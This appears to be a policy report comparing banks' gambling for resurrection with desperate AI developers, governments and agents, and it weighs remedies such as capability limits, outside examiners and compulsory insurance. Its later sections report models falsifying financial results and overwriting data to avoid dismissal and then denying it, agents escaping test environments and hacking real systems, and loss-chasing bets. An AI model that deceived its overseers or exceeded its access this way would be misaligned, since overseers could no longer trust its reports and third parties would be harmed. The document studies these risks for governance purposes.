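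The way a bank treats deferred pay when it fails makes a large difference. Suppose a manager owns 10 percent of the shares in the worked example and the bank also owes them 3 in deferred pay, as part of its debt of 100. The bank could cancel the 3 if it fails, or it could treat the manager like any other creditor and pay whatever share of the debt it can. Assume that regulators close the bank if it stays insolvent. The manager's average payoffs are:

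| Manager has | Decline at 105 | Bet at 105 | Decline at 96 | Bet at 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Shares, plus pay cancelled in a failure | 3.50 | 1.18 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Shares, plus pay treated as debt | 3.50 | 3.08 | 2.88 | 2.68 |

Like charter value, pay that the bank cancels if it fails makes the manager careful at 105 but keener to bet at 96. Pay that the bank treats as debt discourages the bet in both cases, because the manager recovers less when the other creditors do. At 96, however, a debt claim of less than 2 would not outweigh what the manager's shares gain from the bet.

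Some evidence supports paying managers partly in debt. Aldunate and colleagues cite a 2016 study by van Bekkum, which found that banks took less risk when their managers held more of this debt. They also cite several studies in which tying bankers more closely to shareholders, without exposing them to further losses, led to excessive risk, hidden losses and less new equity. Cautious managers may prefer debt-like pay, so the pay may not fully explain van Bekkum's result.

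In October 2025 British regulators cut the minimum deferral period for the most senior bankers' bonuses to four years, roughly half the previous requirement, and allowed them to receive part of a bonus after the first year. A shorter period gives bad loans less time to show up before the manager has the money.

### Personal accountability

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began in 2016, requires a bank to state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each area. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach of the rules in their area. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail commits a separate crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

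These rules address a common defense after a failure, that someone else was in charge. They could have helped at Barings, where several managers had some responsibility for Leeson and none supervised him properly. But personal penalties are small compared with a bank's losses. In 2023 regulators fined a former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 over a failed computer upgrade, having already fined the bank £48.65 million for the same failure.

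It is hard to tell how much the regime has reduced risk, because it applied to all British banks at once. In July 2025 the government and regulators proposed simplifying it, aiming to halve the burden on firms.

### The judgment-proof problem

All of these penalties work only if the person has something left to lose. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed the general case in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A judgment-proof person or firm is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. If a firm with assets of 10 could cause harm of 1,000, it acts as if the harm were 10.

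To see why, let *x* be the effort the firm puts into avoiding an accident, measured in money, and let *p*(*x*) be the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. The harm is *H* and the firm's assets are *A*. A firm that could pay for all the harm would minimize

*x* + *p*(*x*)*H*,

while a firm with assets below *H* minimizes

*x* + *p*(*x*)*A*.

The first firm adds care until another unit of effort would save less than one unit of expected harm, or −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1. The second stops when −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1, which is sooner. For illustration, suppose that the chance of an accident is 0.1 × e^(−*x*) and the harm is 1,000:

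| Firm's assets | Care chosen | Chance of accident | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.1% | 1 |

The poorest firm takes no care at all. Raising damages from 1,000 to a million would not change its behavior, because it can't pay either amount. Debts matter too, since the owners of a firm with assets of 1,000 and debts of 990 have only 10 to lose. The threat of a lawsuit therefore deters a firm less as it approaches insolvency.

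A negligence rule, under which a firm owes nothing if it takes the required care, reduces the problem. In the example, if the law requires care of 4.6, a firm with assets above about 368 will meet that standard, even though the harm is 1,000. A firm with assets of 10 still does better by taking no care and risking a lawsuit.

One remedy is to make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, it charges a premium of 100 if the firm takes no care and 1 if the firm spends 4.6 on care. The firm then has a good reason to be careful, and a firm that can't afford insurance has to stay out of the business. The firm would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because going without costs it 1 on average, while insurance and the necessary care together cost 5.6.

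If the insurer can't observe how careful the firm is, however, a fully insured firm has no reason to take care. The insurer could make the firm pay the first part of any loss, but a firm with assets of 10 can't pay more than 10, which is the same problem as in the top row of the table. The insurer also needs enough money to pay the claims, which the thrifts' insurer did not have.

The law can instead require a minimum level of assets. In the example, a minimum of 100 would reduce the chance of an accident from 10 percent to 1 percent, but it would also exclude a poor firm that would have been careful anyway. As with bank capital, the minimum has to apply after losses, not just at the start.

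## How a gamble with AI compares with a financial one

The judgment-proof problem may also apply to someone close to ruin who is deciding whether to use an untrusted AI, meaning one whose user can't verify that it will pursue the aims it is given. The AI might rescue them or do great damage to other people.

### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a bettor faces ruin if nothing changes. Using the AI brings a 10 percent chance of a rescue worth 100 to the bettor and a 5 percent chance of a disaster in which other people lose 1,000. Otherwise nothing changes. The bettor accepts the gamble because it brings them an average gain of 0.1 × 100, or 10, even though other people lose an average of 0.05 × 1,000, or 50.

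If the disaster would cost a million instead, other people lose 50,000 on average and the bettor still gains 10. The bettor's calculation doesn't include the chance of disaster either.

The loss matters only if the bettor cares about it or shares in it. Suppose the bettor counts each unit of other people's loss as *w* units of their own, and would personally lose *K* in the disaster. If *L* is the loss to others, the bettor accepts when

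0.1 × 100 > 0.05 × (*wL* + *K*),

which simplifies to *wL* + *K* < 200.

If *K* is zero, a disaster with losses of 1,000 deters only bettors whose *w* is at least 0.2, while one with losses of a million deters anyone whose *w* is at least 0.0002. Even slight concern for other people should therefore stop someone from risking a catastrophe, provided they believe the odds. A bettor who wrongly puts the chance of the larger disaster at 1 in 200,000 would take the bet even if they cared about other people's losses as much as their own.

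Limited liability sets *K* at zero for the owner of an insolvent bank. Someone who might die in the disaster has a *K* well above zero, and declines the gamble if they value their life at 200 or more. But their *K* does not increase with the number of other people killed, so it is the same whether the disaster kills a thousand others or a billion.

### A company near failure

An AI developer might have three months of cash left and a new system it hasn't managed to check. If it releases the system and sales take off, the shareholders gain. If the system does serious harm, customers and strangers bear most of the loss, because limited liability protects the shareholders and the company is too poor to pay much in damages. The same applies to a failing firm that relies on someone else's untrusted AI to run its business.

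A failing AI developer may not need new loans to gamble, since releasing a finished system can cost far less than building it. A firm that uses someone else's AI may need only a subscription. Cutting off credit could therefore come too late to prevent the gamble.

The board, the lenders, the firm's suppliers, a regulator or a court could intervene. The lenders have less reason to do so than in the banking example, where the bad bet used up assets that would have repaid them. Releasing an AI system may use up very little of the company's assets, and if it succeeded, the lenders would be repaid too. They may therefore prefer that the company take the risk, unless the victims' claims would compete with their own.

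### A government that is losing

*Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) applied the idea from finance to leaders at war. In its model, citizens know less than their leader about whether a war is worth fighting, so they judge the leader by the result. The threat of removal deters leaders from reckless wars. But it also encourages a losing leader to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, because stopping would mean removal from office.

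Hidden information isn't essential to the argument. Goemans and Fey (2008), in *Risky but Rational*, model leaders who care only about staying in office and whose supporters can see how the war is going. Let *x* be the outcome, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let *m* be the number of people whose majority support the leader needs. In a simple version, the leader's chance of staying in office is roughly

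N(√*m* × (*x* − 0.5)),

where N is the same bell-curve function as in the Black–Scholes formula. With 200 supporters, here is what happens if the leader can swap the expected outcome for a coin flip that makes it better or worse by 0.1:

| Expected outcome | Chance of staying without the gamble | Chance of staying with the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 24% | 39% |
| 0.55 | 76% | 61% |

The gamble leaves the average outcome of the war unchanged, but it helps a leader who is losing and hurts one who is winning.

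Goemans and Fey suggest that a leader can create such a gamble by introducing a new weapon or strategy. Their main case is Germany in the winter of 1916–17. Its leaders were desperate for a peace they could present as good enough, so they chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war.

Handing an untrusted AI control of weapons or military planning could be a gamble of the same kind. The leader and their closest supporters would gain most if the gamble succeeded, while soldiers and civilians on all sides would bear most of the loss if it failed. A government is also less likely than a company to run out of resources to gamble with, because it can tax, borrow and conscript. A legislature, the courts, the generals or the voters might stop the gamble. If they don't, only other states can, by force or by offering better terms.

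A government can rely less on its losses being limited when the technology could harm everyone. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states racing to deploy a technology that is risky for both. The state that is behind deploys early only if it is fairly capable and the two states are highly hostile to each other. Otherwise it waits, unless it catches up. Such a state still has something to lose, unlike the owner of an insolvent bank, so *K* is above zero. Hostility makes the rescue worth more.

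In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning.

### An AI agent that has fallen behind

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Suppose a firm gives an agent a budget to trade with, and the agent loses most of the money. If the agent then raises its stakes and wins, the firm keeps the profit and the agent gets whatever its training or instructions lead it to pursue, such as a high score. If the agent loses again, the firm and possibly outsiders bear the loss.

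Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, show how an agent could acquire limited liability by accident. Their agent collects rewards and penalties until its budget reaches zero, when the task ends. A penalty larger than the remaining budget therefore counts only up to that budget. In their example, an AI assistant is trying to please a user whose patience is the budget. With a budget of 10 and one answer left, it compares:

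| Answer | Possible results | True average | Average the agent counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent chooses the very detailed answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would cut the true average to −40.5 but leave the agent's figure at 9.

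The model also predicts that an agent with a small budget and many rounds left tends to protect the budget, because it would lose future rewards if it ran out. Charter value makes a bank's owner cautious in the same way. The danger of gambling is greatest when the budget is small and few rounds remain. These predictions assume an agent that plans perfectly and ignores everything after the task ends, which real systems may not do.

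The firm can normally stop an agent by shutting it down or withdrawing its access to money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that this may be disruptive where a lot depends on the agent, and may fail if the agent can resist. Fines and disgrace are also less likely to work on an agent than on a trader, because an agent need not have human motives. Giving it such motives, such as a wish to keep its own money or freedom, could bring it into conflict with its user.

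### Language models that chase losses

Researchers have begun to test whether language models, the systems behind most current agents, gamble badly. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six small or older models $100 each to play a simulated slot machine. The machine paid three times the stake 30 percent of the time, so each bet lost 10 percent of the stake on average and the best choice was not to play.

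When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than about 3 percent of games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, the rate ranged from 5 to 72 percent. To find out why, the researchers gave the worst performer, LLaMA-3.1-8B, one extra freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Researchers set the stake at $70 | 2% |
| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% |
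| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

The big jump came when the model could reset its stake after each round. It then played about 16 rounds, whereas with a fixed stake it usually stopped at its first loss. The rules may explain part of the jump, because a player who loses $70 out of $100 can't cover another $70 bet, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. In a separate test, three other models played with bets that were either fixed at the maximum or freely chosen up to it. On average they went bankrupt more often when they could choose, even when the maximum was only $10.

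The model's betting looks more like a trader chasing losses than an insolvent bank gambling for resurrection. The model starts with money, and nobody else pays if it loses. It may also just be playing badly, since explicitly instructing it to maximize expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting.

### Results on newer models

Two studies from 2026 tested more capable models and found fewer signs of desperate betting. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on a simulated season of English football, five times each. Every model lost money on average, and 6 of the 25 runs lost everything, though none of those six were by GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it couldn't beat the bookmakers and cut its bets to pennies. In another, Claude reduced its stakes after a series of losses.

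At least some of the ruin came from incompetence. In one run, another model, Kimi K2.5, wrote a correct formula for sizing its bets but never managed to use it, then accidentally staked 98 percent of its remaining money on one match.

Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested six models at poker, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They cut one player's chips from 1,000 to 500 or 100 without changing the other players' chips. Most models played fewer hands when they were short of chips. GPT-5.4 kept playing but raised less often when it had only 100, and Gemini's play hardly changed.

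This is fairly good evidence against a general habit of making a last stand, but it has two gaps. The study counted how often a model raised before the shared cards appeared, but not by how much, so a model that played few hands and bet everything on them would look cautious. The models also saw only the current state of the game, so they knew they had few chips but had no record of losing them.

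Other experiments suggest that behavior depends heavily on the role a model is given. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's investment experiment with OpenAI's o4-mini. Acting alone, the model gave only $4.65 million of a $20 million budget to a failing division it had chosen itself, slightly less than it gave when a predecessor had made the choice. When two copies decided together as equals, they put more into the failing division in 99 percent of trials. The model also favored a failing division when it played an executive with a divorce, a child's tuition to pay and stock options tied to that division, though that prompt strongly encouraged the choice.

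Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe a closer parallel to the rogue trader in *Survive at All Costs*. They had four models from 2025 report a company's annual results, and warned them that consecutive losses would lead to their dismissal. All the reports were accurate in the two profitable years. By the third year of losses, the models reported a false profit in 14 of the 20 runs and overwrote the original data in 9. When the researchers asked about the changes, three of the four models denied making them, even when shown evidence. With only five runs per model, the exact rates are uncertain. The threat was also present in the profitable years, so comparing them with the loss years can't show whether the models falsified results to avoid dismissal or out of a general reluctance to report bad news.

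None of these games shows that a model would gamble with a real firm's money. The models playing poker were even told in the prompt that no real money was involved. The games also don't test the central claim about gambling for resurrection, which concerns losses that fall on someone else. A better experiment would offer an agent the bad bet from the earlier banking example, once with assets of 110 and once with 96, and vary who covers the shortfall. If the agent took the bet only at 96, and only when others would pay, that would be much stronger evidence of gambling for resurrection.

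### Where the comparison breaks down

Equity gives regulators a number for how close a bank is to ruin, even if they argue about it. The other actors have no agreed equivalent. A company's accounts show whether it can pay its debts, but a rich company may still take desperate risks if its managers think losing a race would ruin it. A leader's hold on office is even harder to measure. It may not even be clear what would count as ruin for an AI agent.

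The possible losses also differ. A bank's lenders can't lose more than the bank owes them, and the American government could afford to pay even for the thrift crisis. Harm from an AI system has no such limit and could exceed what any fund could pay. Money also can't reverse the harm if people die or permanently lose control of the system.

A government that gambles with AI lacks the outside check that eventually stopped even the worst thrifts, because no insurer or regulator has the power to shut it down.

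The most important difference is that an untrusted AI, unlike a property loan, may have aims of its own. A thrift that lent to a developer could study how similar projects had turned out. An AI system with other aims might behave well in every test and misreport its results, so its record would be a poor guide to the odds. Winning might not bring a rescue either, because a government could defeat its enemy with the system's help and then find that the system no longer follows its orders.

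## Which financial remedies carry over to AI

A gamble for resurrection requires that the bettor's losses are limited, that the bettor has something to stake, and that nobody is both able and willing to stop the bet. Each financial remedy targets one of these conditions, and most have some counterpart in AI policy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, compares outside evaluators to bank supervisors. The other comparisons, and the verdicts on them, are this report's inferences from how the remedies work in finance.

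### Capability limits as triggers

The law on bank capital bases its trigger on how little the owners have left to lose, while the closest proposal for AI bases it on how capable a model is.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that broke it. The 1991 banking law specifies all three for banks.

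The suggested measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's own figures, although they tell competitors where the company stands. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over *n* words

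perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one fifth has a perplexity of 5, and better models score lower. (Real models predict fragments of words, but the idea is the same.) Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and as a measure would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. Loss is measured before that stage begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so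 a limit on loss would not have distinguished between them.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, show how easily a developer could game a limit on perplexity. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct words a probability of zero. More subtly, a developer could train a model with a perplexity of 5 to give one word in every hundred a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Its perplexity would rise to about 49, but it would predict the other 99 words as well as before. Like a bank that reclassifies its bonds, the developer would have changed the measurement without changing the risk.

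Larsen and colleagues think competent auditors could catch the crude tricks by reading the training code and data and trying to draw out hidden abilities. They would support the limit if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They worry more about what they call overhang. During a pause, developers would keep discovering better training methods without using them, so one that broke the limit could catch up very quickly. So the longer the limit has been in force, the better a bet breaking it becomes for a desperate developer.

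None of these measures depends on how desperate a developer is. If two developers have identical models, but one has years of cash and the other has three months' worth, a capability limit treats them the same, whereas a capital ratio would identify the weaker one. A capability limit can still work on desperate developers if someone enforces it, just as a speed limit works on drivers who are late even though the police don't know who they are. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". The developer with three months of cash couldn't have afforded that, so its promise to pause would be unreliable.

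A financial trigger could fill the gap. For example, a developer with less than a year's worth of cash might need outside approval before releasing a more capable system. The figures would be easy to get from a publicly listed company, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed paperwork to list its shares. The trigger would miss a company that has plenty of cash but is still desperate to win a race, and it might deter investors.

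### Who sets the limit, and who enforces it

Developers already set some triggers for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists a threshold for the automation of AI research, which the company had updated since its previous report. The evaluation group METR later examined this part of the report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An update doesn't necessarily loosen a threshold, but the thrifts' regulator lowered its capital minimum when too many thrifts were about to miss it, and a developer short of money would face the same temptation to loosen its thresholds.

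The European Commission regulates general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*).

The judgment-proof problem weakens the fines. A company with three months of cash may not survive to pay €15 million, so it has little reason to fear the fine. Losing the European market, however, would reduce what the company gains if its gamble succeeds. In the earlier example, a bettor facing ruin had a 10 percent chance of a rescue worth 100. If Europe accounts for 30 of that 100, a ban cuts the average gain from 10 to 7. A company in that position would still take the bet, unless it needs European sales to survive.

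The ban also applies to products, but some of the danger arises earlier, during testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other organizations' systems. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing (The Next Web 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*).

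Capability triggers could therefore work on companies, but only if the law sets the level, an outsider takes the measurement, and the restriction follows automatically. They are much less effective on states. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military or national security uses, and a government that is losing a war can repeal its own limits.

### Outside examiners

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every leading AI developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei says this has precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to it immediately, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the other developers.

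Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, rejects the comparison because the government requires banks to accept supervisors and backs the requirement with the threat of heavy fines. Without that, he expects something closer to the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company's books before it collapsed. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that would eventually apply for one. The thrifts also hired away experienced examiners by offering higher pay.

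Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR lacks the independence the law requires of an auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

METR's published work looks more critical than Arthur Andersen's, though. In May 2026, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently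 ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason for reassurance goes away as the models improve. A bank examiner might have a similar concern about a thrift that is solvent only while interest rates stay low.

The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. The terms have improved. Since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

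Merely having to hand over records can help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, because the first search had missed a set of them. (Société Générale's accountants caught Kerviel in a similar way, while working on something else.)

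Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which the company had its own model, Claude, review. Six people reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 12 years of working days to review them. So examiners have to rely on AI to read the evidence, which is a problem if they are trying to determine whether they can trust that AI. They should at least reread a random sample themselves, or use a model from another company.

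Outside examination carries over to AI companies better than any other remedy, but Karpf is right about its weakest point. Ohio's examiners wrote frank reports about Home State, and their superiors let it keep growing. METR can also publish a frank report, but it can't stop a release. The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't fix this. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) and creates no binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says its terms amount to telling companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

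Evaluators should also look at the company's finances, as bank examiners do, because a failing company may cut its safety team first, even if that team looked adequate when the company was profitable.

A state would have to let in examiners from its own legislature or from a rival. Legislators might get their examiners in during peacetime. A rival's inspectors would want to see the military systems that the state most wants to hide, and software is easier to hide than missiles.

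### Reporting incidents

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The delay alone doesn't show that anyone hid the breach, since a company can take months to find out what its agents have done. But three months is a long delay, given that Leeson lost most of Barings' money in two months.

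Some laws now set reporting deadlines. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the incidents it covers involve injury, death or a heightened risk of catastrophe, so it might not cover a breach like the one in Australia. Even if it did, the report would go to California's emergency office, not to the victim.

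A company near ruin has the strongest reason to stay quiet about an incident, because the news could end the sale or investment it is counting on. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation won't change that. Employees are a better safeguard, since they can find another job and don't share the owners' incentive to gamble. The law protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Extending that protection to finance staff would also help, because they are likely to be the first to know that the company is desperate.

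The amnesty problem from trading also arises with AI. If regulators punish every incident a company reports, companies will report fewer. The Commission plans to investigate incidents that the companies themselves disclosed. A sensible rule would reduce the fine for a prompt report and raise it steeply for a late one, without letting a company keep anything it gained from the incident.

Governments have almost nothing comparable, and secrecy laws can make it a crime to blow the whistle on a military system. One small step is an incident-reporting hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It could keep one side from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, but it wouldn't stop a government from taking the risk that led to the accident.

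### Liability after Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial companions, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors (Futurism 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). In early December it said a buyer had bid just over $32 million for its platform, subject to court approval. If a court had awarded victims $320 million and the bid were the only money available, they would get about 10 cents on the dollar, minus whatever went to lawyers and any secured lenders.

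That is the judgment-proof problem after the harm, while Shavell's argument is about how careful a company decides to be beforehand. A billion-dollar company has plenty to lose, so Character.AI may not have been judgment-proof when it made its safety decisions. But a high valuation doesn't mean a company has the cash to pay damages. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders, and the company used part of this to buy out investors. The first lawsuit over a death came that October. Investors who have already been bought out lose nothing when a court later rules against the company, whatever the purpose of the deal was.

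The families also sued Google, which suggests a partial remedy. If the law made rich partners liable for harm from systems they fund or license, the partners would have reason to check those systems. Double liability gave bank shareholders a similar reason to check their banks. Partner liability would also make large companies more reluctant to support small ones, including careful ones.

### Punitive damages and compulsory insurance

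In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) argues that because nobody can collect damages after a large enough catastrophe, courts should award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. These damages would be proportional to the risk of catastrophe that the developer took. He also proposes compulsory insurance and strict liability, which would make developers pay even if they weren't negligent.

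Suppose a system has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 million of harm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The catastrophe accounts for nearly all of the average harm:

| | Chance per year | Harm | Average harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident | 1 in 100 | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Catastrophe | 1 in 10,000 | $1 trillion | $100 million |

To make the developer face the full $100.1 million, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages for each ordinary accident, because 0.01 × $10 billion is $100 million. Somebody might be able to pay $10 billion, whereas nobody could pay $1 trillion.

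A developer with assets of $500 million can't pay either, so it expects to lose only about $5 million a year and takes too little care. Weil's plan therefore needs the insurance. If the law requires $10 billion of cover before release, the premium is about $100 million a year. A company with three months of cash probably can't pay that, so it can't release the system. Because the premium is due before release, it prevents the bet, unlike an extra charge that an insolvent bank's owner pays only after a win.

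There are serious objections. The punitive damages in the example are a thousand times the compensation, while the US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be constitutional. Courts would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right award would be $1 billion. Insurers would have the same difficulty, with no past catastrophes to learn from. The FDIC has had trouble setting premiums even with decades of bank failures to study.

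Weil's method works if dangerous systems tend to have small accidents first. But an untrusted AI with aims of its own might behave well until it could do something drastic, in which case there would be no smaller accident to punish.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) concluded that regulation has the advantage over liability when those who cause harm can't pay for it or are likely to escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to a desperate AI developer. Current law does little to help. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software sold after December 9, 2026, make it easier for injured people to sue, but they don't require a company to be able to pay.

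Compulsory insurance therefore looks worthwhile for companies, mainly as a barrier to release, and ordinary damages look useful only against companies with a lot to lose. Neither would do much to restrain a state, because governments decide when people may sue them. American law, for example, bars claims over the US military's combat activities in wartime.

### Limits on computing power

Barings could have limited its losses by capping the cash it sent to Singapore. The AI counterpart is a cap on computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computing power is a good target for regulation because large data centers are easy to detect, chips are easy to count and withhold, and very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

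Existing rules mostly use computing power to decide which developers need monitoring. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, so the threshold is more like a reporting requirement than a cap.

A cap on training could work well. A cloud company that rents out chips could refuse a very large order until someone had matched it to an approved project, much as Barings' London office should have matched Leeson's requests for cash to real trades. Larsen and colleagues warn that a developer forced to move its chips from research to other work could later move them back, causing a jump in progress. The cap therefore has to stay in force even when the developer most wants to break it.

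Like a cut in credit, a cap comes too late if a failing developer already has a dangerous model, because running the model takes only a small fraction of the chips used to train it. At that stage, it would be more useful to require both the company and an outsider who holds no shares in it to approve the model's release.

Stake limits also suit AI agents, as the slot machine experiment suggests. A company can set an agent's spending limit in a system that the agent can't change, and lower it automatically after losses.

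Export controls between states serve the same purpose as a funding limit. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and Amodei wants to keep those restrictions. Export controls slow down a government that can't make its own chips, but they don't remove the chips it already has, and they may make that government more desperate. The American oil embargo of 1941 was meant to restrain Japan, but it helped persuade Japan's leaders that they had to fight before their oil reserves ran out.

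### Softer exits

All the remedies so far make the gamble harder or more expensive. Another approach gives a losing actor a better option than gambling. In the earlier example, the gamble was worth 10 to the bettor and cost other people 50 on average. If those people offered the bettor a safe exit worth 12, both sides would gain.

The danger is that a generous exit rewards whatever recklessness led to it. Suppose a company that is still healthy can follow a careful plan worth 32, or a reckless plan that is equally likely to bring 50 or ruin. If it is ruined, it takes the exit or the gamble, whichever is worth more:

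| Exit worth | What a ruined company does | Value of reckless plan | Plan the company chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gambles | 30 | Careful |
| 12 | Takes the exit | 31 | Careful |
| 20 | Takes the exit | 35 | Reckless |

An exit worth between 10 and 14 prevents the last gamble without making the reckless plan attractive. Such an exit does little harm because a ruined company already had the gamble to fall back on. In practice nobody will know these numbers precisely, so whoever designs an exit should set its value low and watch whether companies take it.

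A merger is one such exit. OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing and start assisting it. A developer that expects a reasonable place in the winning project has less reason to release an untested system. But a company can easily make such a promise when it expects to win, and competition law may block the cooperation. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption so that they can coordinate on safety, a request that Hanley and Rao (2026) call "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

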